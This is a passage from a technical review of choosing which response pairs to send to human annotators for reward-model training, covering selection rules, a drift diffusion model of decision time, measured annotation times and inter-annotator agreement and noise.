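| DTS (two responses likely to be best) | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |

Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 large-gap pairs beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs. All the methods used the same prompts, so the saving factor s was at least 6 with this judge. The benefit for reward models is less certain. When the team repeated the two large-gap rules with five random seeds, they had average gains of 0.277 and 0.282 on RewardBench 2, about the same as the 0.278 for random selection in the main comparison.

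The two studies used different models to measure the reward gap. Yang's team used the rewards of the model they were training. If that model already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, the label changes it only slightly. Melikidze's team predicted the gap with a separate reward model, then trained a language model that had not seen the pairs. The language model could still learn a lot from a pair that the reward model separated by a wide margin.

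The pools also differed. Eight responses from one model may be similar in quality, while a pool of 30 models contains both excellent and very poor ones. Neither study varied the pool and the source of the predictions separately, so we don't know how much each contributed. Yang and colleagues also link the Muldrew team's use of large gaps to its very small number of labels.

Label noise may give an advantage to rules that pick pairs with large score gaps once people replace the judge. Melikidze and colleagues argue that a clear contrast gives a stronger learning signal than two very similar answers. Human annotators would add random noise to close pairs, but the judge in their study did not, because it always chose the higher-scoring answer.

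Small margins don't always mean hard questions, however. The model that Yang's team trained predicted the judge's choice correctly 54% to 55% of the time on pairs with small margins, and only 61% to 63% of the time on pairs with large ones. A margin that predicts the judge's choice so poorly can't reliably identify the pairs a person would find close, and some small-margin pairs may have been like pair B. The team acknowledges that it counted every pair as equally expensive, although some are harder to annotate.

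Nobody timed people on either set of pairs. The large-gap rules typically paired a response scoring about 4.7 out of 5 with one scoring about 2. Many annotators would probably spot that difference faster than the difference in a random pair. But a fluent response with a factual error can score badly for truthfulness and still take several minutes to check.

### Questions that people find easy

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) argues that choosing questions by mutual information makes them easier to answer. Its robots learn what a person wants by showing two possible movements and asking which is better. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Asking someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second would halve the possibilities, but the person couldn't see the difference.

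An established rule called volume removal can produce such questions. It aims to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible, and for two options its score depends only on the average prediction:

1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)²

The maximum is 0.5, which pair A, pair B and two identical movements all reach. The formula therefore rates a question that teaches the robot nothing among the best. Mutual information gives identical movements a score of zero. It favours questions where the robot can't predict the answer but expects the person to be sure of it.

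The team tested this with 15 people in two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot tossing an object into baskets. Another 12 people worked with a physical Fetch robot. Everyone answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule produced each question. After each question, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy the choice was.

Participants found the mutual-information questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and the difference was significant in both simulations. When they later compared the behaviours the robot had learned from each set of answers, they preferred the one learned from the mutual-information questions.

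This is direct evidence from people that the choice of rule affects difficulty, but it doesn't show that k would be below 1. The study measured ease rather than time, and it compared two active rules. Random selection appeared only in the experiments with simulated users, where mutual information led to slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions and far fewer than volume removal. A cautious reading is that mutual information avoided the extra difficulty that volume removal introduced.

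Bıyık and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty for each question from its mutual information, and stopping when no remaining question scores above zero. The penalty could be the time a person needs to answer. For text, a project could estimate that time from the length of the two responses, which would address the problem of long pairs like the one about gold. The project would have to decide how many minutes a bit of information is worth.

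### When the model is wrong about people

Mutual information subtracts the models' estimate of how divided people will be, and that estimate can be wrong. Suppose people are evenly split over a pair, but two models confidently predict one choice and two confidently predict the other. The formula still gives 0.71 bits, the same score as pair B, so annotators receive an ambiguous pair that the rule has classed as clear. Bıyık and colleagues name this dependence on an accurate model of the person as a limitation of their approach.

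Their robots learned a reward that was a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed and distance from an obstacle, so the team could draw samples from the whole range of plausible weights. A neural network has too many weights for this to be practical. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, call measuring the uncertainty of large reward models a key challenge. Their method tracks uncertainty in a small subspace of the network's weights. It matched or beat four alternatives on calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities agree with actual frequencies, but the tests used simulated control tasks rather than language.

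An uncertainty rule can end up picking close pairs. InfoMax picks the pair with the widest range between the optimistic and pessimistic predictions, and its pairs had about half the score gap of random ones. Melikidze and colleagues found that it often chose responses from smaller, older models, whose quality was erratic and therefore hard to predict. Two such responses may both be mediocre and so have similar scores.

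The Bradley-Terry formula adds to this tendency. If the predicted gap in reward is 0, give or take 1, the probability ranges from 27% to 73%, a spread of 46 points. If the gap is 3, give or take 1, the range is 88% to 98%, a spread of 10 points. The model is equally unsure of the rewards in both cases, but InfoMax scores the near-tie much higher. Ensemble variance and mutual information also favor near-ties. With two models at the ends of each range, mutual information is 0.16 bits for the near-tie and 0.03 bits for the clearer pair. Both rules still give zero to a pair like A, where the models agree on 0.5, but they don't avoid close pairs in general.

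InfoMax differs from mutual information because it doesn't subtract the uncertainty attributed to people. Its result is therefore a reason to be cautious about uncertainty rules, but it doesn't refute the argument in *Asking Easy Questions*.

Collecting several independent votes on each pair would help test that argument on a given project. If people choose as the models predict, two annotators will agree about 90% of the time on pairs like B and 50% of the time on pairs like A. If agreement on the pairs with the highest mutual information is no better than on random pairs, the rule isn't selecting clearer questions for that project's annotators. An ordinary calibration check would not be enough, because it only tests whether the first response won about half the time across all pairs with an average prediction of, say, 0.5, and both kinds of pairs could pass.

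## Measuring how long the chosen items take

A selection rule that favours close comparisons gives annotators harder choices, and budgeting for them requires knowing how many minutes they add. With plausible numbers, a standard model of decision-making predicts a slowdown of only a few per cent when annotators have a page of text to read. In two studies that timed annotators on shorter texts, the slowdown ranged from zero to about 25 per cent.

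### Why close choices take longer

The drift diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, describes a choice between two options as a build-up of evidence. The evidence starts at zero and moves partly at random, but on average it drifts towards the option the person prefers. Each option has a barrier at distance a from zero, and the person chooses an option when the evidence reaches its barrier. A strong preference produces a fast drift and a quick decision. If the person likes both options equally, there is no drift, and the decision takes longer because the evidence reaches a barrier only through random movement.

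Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the formulas for a simple version, in which the random movement has a variance of one unit per second. If v is the speed of the drift and p is the chance that the person picks the option they prefer, then:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The formula for p is the Bradley-Terry formula, with 2av as the gap in reward. Solving it for v and substituting the result gives the decision time in terms of p:

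average decision time = a² × 2(2p − 1) / ln(p / (1 − p))

As p approaches 0.5, the time approaches a². The table shows how it falls as the choice becomes clearer. The last two columns assume that a² is 20 seconds and that reading both responses takes 60 seconds:

| Chance of the likelier choice | Decision time | Decision time if a² = 20 s | Total with 60 s of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | a² | 20 s | 80 s |
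| 0.75 | 0.91a² | 18 s | 78 s |
| 0.9 | 0.73a² | 15 s | 75 s |
| 0.99 | 0.43a² | 9 s | 69 s |

Deciding takes 2.3 times as long for a coin toss as for a near-certain choice, but the ratio is much smaller once reading time is included. If every random pair had a p of 0.9 and every chosen pair were a coin toss, the time ratio k would be only 1.07. If reading time grows in proportion to length, responses that are 10% longer would add six seconds, slightly more than going from a p of 0.9 to a coin toss would add. For long texts, a selection rule may therefore affect annotation time more through the length of the responses it picks than through how closely matched they are.

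This calculation assumes that people finish reading before they start to decide. When two responses are nearly tied, they may reread both or check a claim in a source, which would make k higher than the model predicts.

When people have almost nothing to read, they take much longer to choose between closely matched options. Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, asked 42 students and 164 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to choose between pairs of well-known people, places or films. The students took about 2 seconds to choose between the mathematicians Gauss and L'Hôpital, and chose Gauss 89% of the time. They took 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, and split 59% to 41%. Across all the pairs, both groups tended to answer more slowly when the vote was closer.

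The formula predicts a smaller difference between those two pairs, with the film choice taking only about 1.3 times as long. This may be because 89% is a share of the group, whereas p describes one person. Most students may have been almost certain about Gauss, while many hesitated over the films. Similarly, an even split among annotators doesn't prove that a pair takes long to judge.

Fast answers can also be careless. The Mechanical Turk workers averaged 2.11 seconds per choice, compared with 3.18 for the students, and their choices were closer to random. In the drift diffusion model, a less careful person has nearer barriers. Suppose someone picks the response they prefer 90% of the time and then, late in a shift, halves the distance a. Their decision time falls by 69%, but they now pick the response they prefer only 75% of the time. If the time per comparison falls, the project team should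 check whether agreement has fallen too before concluding that the pairs have become easier.

### What response times add to choices

If close choices tend to be slow, response times carry information about how strong a preference is. In the drift diffusion model, with one option scored as +1 and the other as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals v/a, the strength of the preference (v) relative to the person's caution (a).

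Li and colleagues show that measuring decision times helps most when preferences are strong. Someone who picks one option 99% of the time and someone who picks it 99.9% of the time will often give the same answers in 50 trials, but their average decision times differ by about a third (0.43a² and 0.29a²). Decision times add little when preferences are weak, because the average changes by just over 1% between someone who picks an option 50% of the time and someone who picks it 60% of the time. That difference is far too small to detect in a few votes.

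To test the idea, the team took three existing datasets of people's choices and response times, fitted the model to each participant, and used the fitted models to simulate answers. An algorithm then had a fixed amount of answering time to find each simulated participant's favorite option. It made fewer mistakes when it learned from both choices and response times than from choices alone.

The same experiment included a selection rule that favours close choices. Under the time limit, it made more mistakes than a rule that treated close and clear choices alike, even though both learned only from choices. Favouring close choices had helped on synthetic problems when preferences were moderately strong, but those tests treated every question as taking the same time and used the person's true preferences to select questions. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to longer response times and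 to errors in estimating which choices are close. The result shows that a rule can look efficient per label but lose its advantage when time is limited and its predictions are imperfect. Because both conditions changed at once, it doesn't show how many of the extra mistakes were due to time.

The method is harder to apply to language-model outputs. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports gains on benchmarks of image preferences, where people can see both options at a glance. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the drift diffusion model to pairs of text responses, but its formula has no term for reading time. Li's team does include time for taking in the question, and assumes it is the same for every question a person answers. That is reasonable for short questions, but not when one pair of responses has 60 words and the next has 600.

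In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used response times to estimate preference strength in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model responses. They trained reward models to treat faster choices as stronger preferences, comparing times only within the same annotator and among texts of similar length. These models scored 47.2% on the RewardBench 2 test, about the same as models given the strengths in random order (47.7%) and below models that ignored strength (52.6%). Models that used agreement between annotators to estimate strength did better, scoring 55.6%.

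The team thinks the way time was recorded probably explains this result. During the recorded time, MultiPref's annotators also rated how strong their preference was, judged each response on several qualities and wrote justifications. A long time could therefore mean a hard choice or a long explanation, so these data can't show whether close text comparisons are slow.

### Five selection rules against the clock

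Varadarajan, Juhng and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer and Active Learning for Dissonance Detection*, timed annotators on items chosen by several selection rules, including random selection. The task was classification rather than preference. Annotators read two thoughts from the same tweet and decided whether they conflicted (dissonance), followed from one another or did neither. In one dissonant tweet, the writer wished they could hold grudges and then said it was good that they couldn't. Only about 4% of randomly drawn tweets contain dissonance, so under random selection most of the annotation budget goes to other items.

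Besides random selection, the team tested four rules:

- Predictive entropy picks the items whose class the model is least able to predict.
- CoreSet picks items that together represent the whole pool.
- Contrastive selection picks items that look similar to the model but receive very different predictions.
- The rare-class rule picks the items most likely to be dissonant.

Each rule picked 300 items from a pool of 3,000, and annotators labelled 125 of them while an app recorded the time. The last two columns follow from the published times and shares:

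| Rule | Seconds per item | Share dissonant | k | Seconds per dissonant item found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.96 | 3.2% | 1.00 | 374 |
| Predictive entropy | 12.78 | 6.8% | 1.07 | 188 |
| CoreSet | 11.89 | 6.0% | 0.99 | 198 |
| Contrastive | 11.88 | 4.8% | 0.99 | 248 |
| Rare-class | 13.55 | 7.6% | 1.13 | 178 |

Two of the active rules chose items that took longer to label, and two did not. The annotators also rated each item's difficulty from 0 to 5, and they rated the rare-class items hardest on average. But these ratings are a poor substitute for measuring labeling time. Their correlation with time was only 0.41, and annotators rated CoreSet's items slightly harder than the entropy rule's but labeled them faster.

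Varadarajan and colleagues do not report a significance test for the differences in time, or how much times varied within each rule. With 125 items per rule, the 1.6-second gap between the rare-class rule and random selection would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation were below about 6.4 seconds, roughly half the average time. For the 0.8-second gap under the entropy rule, the standard deviation would have to be below about 3.3 seconds.

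The overlap between rules is another reason to suspect noise. The entropy and rare-class rules chose 88% of the same items in a separate comparison, yet their average times in the timing study differ by 0.77 seconds. If the overlap was similar in that study, the other 12% of items would have to differ by more than six seconds on average to explain the gap. Chance in which 125 items the annotators saw is a simpler explanation. Separately, the app stopped timing at the first label, so it missed any time spent on corrections, which could hide part of the slowdown on hard items.

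Even if the rare-class rule did slow annotators down by 13%, it more than halved the time needed to find a dissonant item, from 374 seconds to 178. The size of that gain is also uncertain, because the random sample contained only about four dissonant items and the rare-class sample nine or ten. It is more certain that the rule reduces the time per dissonant item, because the final dataset of 6,649 items was 10.4% dissonant, and more than half of those 6,649 items came from later rounds with the rare-class and entropy rules.

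Finding more dissonant items doesn't guarantee a better model. After two rounds of labelling, the team measured how often each model ranked a dissonant item above a non-dissonant one. The average score, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.65 for random selection, 0.69 for CoreSet and contrastive selection, 0.70 for entropy and 0.71 for the rare-class rule. CoreSet and contrastive selection, which caused no slowdown, therefore achieved most of the gain over random selection.

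The same trade-off applies to preference data. If every item gets the same number of votes and there is no extra fixed cost, a rule with a k of 1.13 gives a net saving when s is above 1.13.

### Counting words and counting seconds

An older timing study shows how much a real slowdown in annotation can reduce a label saving. In *Annotation Time Stamps*, Tomanek and Hahn had two linguistics students mark the names of people, places and organisations in news reports of plane crashes. The reports came from MUC7, a standard dataset for this task, and the timed version has 3,113 sentences.

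The researchers then ran a replay study with one student's recorded times. An uncertainty rule selected 20 sentences at a time, and a model learned from them until it reached a score of 89% (F-score, which combines how many names it found with how many of its answers were right). The figures are averages over 20 runs:

| | Random selection | Active selection | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and punctuation marks labelled | 60,015 | 32,513 | 46% |
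| Seconds of annotation | about 13,000 | 8,728 | 33% |

The chosen text took about 24% more time per word. This is likely because an uncertainty rule would tend to skip the 37% of sentences that contain no names, so the student probably had more names to mark in each chosen sentence. Marking more names is extra work even if none of the decisions is close.

Active selection still saved a third of the time. But a team that budgeted by word count would have expected to need about 7,000 seconds and would have overrun by about a quarter.

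### Minutes per comparison in 2025 and 2026

A few seconds of hesitation matter less when the whole comparison takes longer. Recently reported times for judging AI outputs range from under a minute to more than an hour. At the low end, *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports 45.2 seconds for a choice between two options and 52.8 seconds for a rating on a five-point scale. A different group of five people used each format, so the difference in time may be due to the people as much as the format.

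The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two legal documents. That is fast for such material, partly because each lawyer compared the same three documents in all three possible pairings, and so had already read both documents by the third comparison. Selection rules that choose a single pair per prompt lose this benefit, so a project that now has people rank several responses together should include the extra reading time per comparison in k.

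In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026), ten volunteers averaged 148 seconds per pair of charts, including the time they spent rating each chart before choosing. Choices between long responses took 419 seconds in a study by CH-Wang and colleagues. Comparing finished professional work, as in OpenAI's GDPval, takes over an hour.

If lowering p from 0.9 to 0.5 adds about 5 seconds, as in the example with a² at 20 seconds, a 45-second comparison takes 12% longer and a 419-second one takes 1% longer. People may also judge long documents more cautiously, which would raise a and so increase the extra time that close pairs take. None of these figures is reported separately for close and clear pairs, so we can use them to budget annotation time but not to estimate k.

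### Logging time so that k means something

The gap between two timestamps includes any time the annotator spent on other things. In *JudgmentBench*, 56 of roughly 3,000 records lasted more than 30 minutes, and the longest lasted 3,244 minutes (54 hours). One record of that length would add 2.1 minutes to the average over the study's 1,530 comparisons, which is more than the median comparison took. The researchers excluded all 56 from their time calculations.

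Using medians would also solve the problem of outliers, but k has to compare averages because the wage bill depends on the total minutes worked. After the exclusions, the lawyers' average time per evaluation was 4.8 minutes across comparisons and rubric scores combined, which is above the median for either method (1.92 and 4.73 minutes). A few slow items account for a large part of the cost but barely affect the median.

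Cutting off long times can bias k too. CH-Wang's team dropped times that were far from the median relative to the interquartile range. If chosen pairs really are slower, such a rule may discard more of their genuine long times, which would make k too low. A generous limit, fixed in advance and applied to both groups, does less harm. Recording pauses directly is better still. Arora, Nyberg and Rosé (2009), in *Estimating Annotation Cost for Active Learning in a Multi-Annotator Environment*, gave people a button to stop the clock. Tomanek and Hahn asked their students to finish each block of items without a break, but not to annotate for too long at a stretch, because fatigue would make the times unreliable. Logging when the annotator leaves the window can catch unreported pauses.

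The interface should time each choice from when both responses appear to the final selection, including any change of mind. Ratings and written reasons need their own timestamps. Otherwise, the decision time can't be separated from the time spent on them, as happened in MultiPref. A project that pays for ratings or reasons should also add up the total time per item, since a hard pair may take longer to explain.

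Annotators can get faster with practice. One of Tomanek and Hahn's two students sped up over the first nine blocks of 500 phrases, while the other showed no such trend. If a project times random pairs in the first week and chosen pairs in the second, and practice cuts the time per pair by 20%, k will come out at 0.8 even if the pairs are equally difficult. Mixing the two kinds in random order, without telling annotators which is which, removes this bias. A short warm-up that doesn't count towards the results also helps.

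Annotators also differ in speed, and the differences depend on the item. Arora and colleagues had groups of four people label the same film reviews and highlight passages that supported their verdicts. The average correlation between two people's times on the same reviews was only 0.39, so a review that was slow for one person was often not slow for another. Review length was the best predictor of time among the text features, but its correlation with time was just 0.36. That explains about 13% of the variation, so word counts alone can't replace timing the annotators.

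Because of these differences, k should be based on comparing each annotator's times only with their own. Suppose a fast annotator takes 2 minutes per random pair and a slow one takes 4, and both take 10% longer on chosen pairs. If the fast annotator judges 80 of 100 chosen pairs but only 20 of 100 random ones, and the slow annotator judges the rest, the average is 2.64 minutes for chosen pairs and 3.6 for random pairs. The pooled k is 0.73, which suggests that chosen pairs take 27% less time, even though both annotators took longer on them. Dividing each annotator's average time on chosen pairs by their own average on random pairs gives the correct value of 1.1.

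Kaufmann's team also grouped pairs by length to isolate the strength of a preference. When k is used for budgeting, it should include any difference in length, because if a rule picks longer responses, the project pays for the extra reading time. Comparing pairs of similar length is still a useful second step, because it shows whether capping length would lower k.

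## Measuring disagreement and what a contested label is worth

In recent datasets, two people comparing the same pair of AI outputs usually agree 55% to 80% of the time. If active selection lowers that rate, a project must either buy more votes, which raises the vote ratio m, or train on noisier labels, which lowers the saving factor s. No published study seems to have measured whether active selection lowers agreement on language-model outputs, so the evidence is indirect.

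### How often people agree

Agreement in *TaP* (2025) is near the top of the range, at close to 80% on pairs of responses to 300 prompts. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured 71.4% agreement on 5,651 pairs of research reports, with three experts judging each pair. In *ReFigBench* (2026), people compared scientific figures that AI systems had rebuilt as editable slides. Independent annotators agreed on 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person judged.

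Raw rates like these are hard to compare, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Chance-corrected measures such as kappa allow for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Lv's experts had two options, so guessing would give 50% agreement and kappa is (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.43. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators each chose from four answers. All three agreed on 39.2% of items and exactly two agreed on another 52.5%, so pairs of annotators agreed 57% of the time on average. Guessing evenly among four answers would give 25%, so kappa is about 0.42. After correcting for chance, the two groups were about equally consistent, although their raw agreement rates differ by 14 points.

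Kappa's correction for chance agreement can mislead when nearly all the labels are the same. On one task in *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 99.5% of 200 items, but kappa was 0.000. This happens when one annotator gives the same answer every time and the other gives a different answer once, because the agreement expected by chance is then also 99.5%. Reporting raw agreement alongside kappa avoids the problem.

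Ties also affect the disagreement rate. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both people picked a side, kappa averaged 0.68. Across all judgments, including ties, a related statistic (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.47.

People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, though the sample is so small that the gap could be due to chance. Some apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals changing their own answers.

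### Slips, unclear instructions and differences in taste

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on a literature review and interviews, distinguishes several causes of bad or conflicting labels. Three matter most for preferences. An annotator may fail to follow the instructions by mistake, which feedback or retraining can fix. The instructions may not settle the answer, in which case the project has to rewrite them. Or the answer may depend on the annotator's own values and opinions. Managers often treat all low agreement as error, but retraining annotators doesn't help when the instructions leave the question open.

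The most detailed figures on disagreement in preference labels come from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*. They studied MultiPref, where four people compared each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each response separately. They called a pair contested if annotators favoured different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

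The researchers then read samples of contested pairs and assigned causes. These were the main ones:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
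| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because annotators can disagree about a pair for several reasons. Style accounts for much of the disagreement. A later paper, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), cites research showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of contested cases in these two datasets.

That figure is less certain than it looks. The last row of the table covers mistakes in the responses, which one annotator may miss and another may notice but forgive, and it doesn't count careless clicks. If someone clicked carelessly on a pair that also differed in length, a researcher reading it later could easily attribute the disagreement to length. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other about causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

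Whether a disagreement comes from unclear instructions or from taste also depends on what the project wants. If the guidelines say nothing about length, annotators who prefer different lengths differ in taste. If the guidelines ask for the shortest complete answer, most of that disagreement should disappear, but the project has then chosen for them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Asking each annotator twice would not reveal the problem, because both apply their own reading consistently.

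Some answers may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri's team looked for near-identical items that the same person had scored twice in PRISM, a dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. Among 44 such cases with identical text, the team attributed 57% to annotators having no real opinion. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Another 32% looked like opinions formed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for one neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These are scores for single responses, so the rates may not apply to comparisons. But *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that preference labels were also unstable: annotators did not notice when experimenters swapped their stated preferences.

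### Whether chosen items divide people more

Hachey, Alex and Becker, in *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, tested this directly on a different kind of task. Two doctoral students in astrophysics marked the names of telescopes, celestial objects and similar terms in the same 1,000 random sentences. The researchers then ranked the sentences by how much two models disagreed about them, the order in which active selection would pick them. Mismatches between the students made up about 16% of the tally of marked phrases in the top 100 sentences, compared with 13.5% in all 1,000.

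Students agreed slightly less on sentences where the models disagreed more. The correlation ranged from −0.04 to −0.15, so the models' disagreement explained at most about 2% of the variation in the students' agreement. In a separate run with real annotators, active selection still reduced the amount of text to label by 38.5%.

Some indirect evidence supports this for preference pairs. Hwang and colleagues found that their experts agreed much more when comparing three systems of clearly different quality than when comparing six, several of which were similar. In *ReFigBench*, an automated judge matched people's choices more often when its scores for the two outputs were further apart. Rules that favour pairs of nearly equal quality should therefore lower agreement.

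But a small predicted gap is a poor predictor of which pairs people disagree on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how well it identified pairs with strong annotator disagreement, using AUROC, the chance that a contested pair ranks above an uncontested one. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The same reward models did predict closer contests on pairs that most annotators called a tie. One trained on majority votes in MultiPref gave the response it scored higher a 66% chance of winning on those pairs, compared with 79% on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner. A smallest-margin rule may therefore pick pairs that people are indifferent about more often than pairs they disagree about. Indifferent people also split if the interface forces them to choose, so the rule could lower agreement without finding any conflict of values.

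*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 144 respondents, 63 of whom had used active learning. Those 63 named hard cases most often as an obstacle, followed by working with several annotators. The survey had no question about whether random items would have been easier. On present evidence, rules that favour near-ties could plausibly lower annotator agreement modestly, but there is little reason to expect this from rules that pick large gaps.

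### The information in a noisy label

If the two responses in a pair are equally likely to be better, a label that is always right carries one bit of information. If the label is wrong with probability e, it carries only 1 − H(e) bits, where H is the binary entropy function that some selection rules use.

A project can't observe e, but it can estimate it from agreement. If two annotators make independent errors at the same rate, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

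agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

A majority of three is wrong when at least two of the three votes are wrong, which has a probability of 3e²(1 − e) + e³. The table applies these formulas to four levels of agreement, including the 72.6% that OpenAI measured among its training labellers:

| Agreement between two people | Error rate e | Bits per label | Labels needed, relative to e = 10% | Chance that a majority of three is wrong |
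|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 10% | 0.53 | 1 | 3% |
| 72.6% | 16% | 0.36 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 62.5% | 25% | 0.19 | 2.8 | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | – | 50% |

A fall in agreement from 72.6% to 62.5% nearly halves the information in each label. Suppose a simulated judge that was equally reliable on all pairs gave a saving factor of 2. If human annotators agreed 72.6% of the time on random pairs and 62.5% on actively selected pairs, the factor would drop to roughly 1.1. A saving measured with human labels already includes this loss, so deducting it would count it twice.

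The calculation assumes the same error rate for every pair, which is rarely true. Lv's experts had a kappa of 0.50 on law and regulation but only 0.35 on the arts. If half of all pairs had no errors and the other half were labeled at random, the average error rate would be 25%. Knowing which pairs were in which half would raise the average information per label from 0.19 bits to 0.5, so it is worth finding out which pairs annotators disagree on.

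A model can match expert labels more often than experts agree with each other. Lv and colleagues describe their 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound, but under the formula above, that rate means each expert is wrong about 17% of the time. A model that always identified the better report would match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three 92% of the time.

### What to do about split votes

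Extra votes on the same pair add less information than votes on new pairs. At an error rate of 25%, the majority verdict of three people gives 0.37 bits, while three votes on three new pairs give 0.57 bits in total. Asking two people and adding a third only when they split takes 2.4 votes on average and gives 0.16 bits per vote, still less than the 0.19 from a single vote on a new pair. Extra votes make more sense for a test set, where each verdict has to be reliable, or when new pairs are scarce. A project that collects them should keep the counts, because knowing whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1 raises the information from 0.37 to 0.45 bits.

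*Re-Active Learning* treats this as a trade-off between relabelling an old item and labelling a new one. *ActiveLab* (2023) estimates which would help more at each step. Both methods were designed for classification. The arithmetic for repeated votes also assumes that annotators' errors are independent. If all three annotators favour longer answers, a majority vote will not remove that bias.

Adjudication, in which people discuss a disagreement or a senior person decides, works best when there is a right answer. When a disagreement is about taste, an adjudicator only adds another, better-paid opinion. Hachey's two students reached an agreement score (F-score) of 85.5 with each other. After they resolved their differences with an astronomer and a linguist, the score against the final version was 91.9. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators reviewed their disagreements about toxic comments and found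 that many of the conflicting answers were compatible. They had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted compatible answers, agreement was at least 72% for every question.

Allowing ties means annotators don't have to guess between nearly equal options, but they vary widely in how often they call one. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. Instructions need to define how close two options must be to count as a tie. Graded answers such as "slightly better" keep more information, which training can use. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) keeps contested pairs but trains the reward model to give the two responses closer scores.

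Dropping contested pairs is simple but wasteful. If a project discarded 39% of its pairs, the contested share in MultiPref, each remaining pair would cost 64% more. A selection rule that favoured contested pairs would raise the cost further, because the project would pay to find more of the pairs it then discarded.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators from ratings of harmful prompts, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators had rated content as more harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. The team leaves open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

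### Modelling and choosing annotators

A model can learn to predict disagreement instead of resolving it. *ACTOR* (2023) gives a classifier a separate output layer for each annotator and reports better results in active learning than with a single shared layer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models to predict the spread of opinions as well as the average, and these models identified strongly contested pairs with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.65. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) extends the approach, using training data from four datasets with several votes per pair. A selection rule could use such predictions to skip or limit contested pairs before anyone reads them, but at an AUROC of 0.65 it would still misjudge many.

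A project can also choose who labels each pair. Liu and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that adds a reliability value β for each annotator:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

If the gap in reward is 1, an annotator with a β of 1 picks the better response 73% of the time, and one with a β of 2 picks it 88% of the time. Under this model, the Fisher information that one choice gives about the size of the gap is β² × P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of picking the better response. On an exact tie, this is 0.25 for the first annotator and 1 for the second, so one choice by the second is as informative as four by the first. If the gap is 3, the figures are 0.045 and 0.010, because the second annotator's choice is almost certain in advance.

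This is consistent with the earlier formula, which gives no bits for a coin toss. Repeated votes can show that the gap between two responses is small, even though a vote on an exact tie can't show which one is better.

The best annotator therefore depends on the pair. Liu and colleagues describe rules that score every combination of comparison and annotator and choose the best. They note that many such rules treat an annotator's reliability as fixed, even though someone who judges code well may judge poetry badly. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) compares about 60 active learning methods that drop one or more traditional assumptions, such as that there is a single annotator who is always right, never tires and charges the same for every question.

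With preference labels, this approach may score people as unreliable because their tastes differ from the majority's, and then stop selecting them. Projects can guard against this by estimating reliability from repeated items, since a person with unusual but settled tastes will give the same answer twice.

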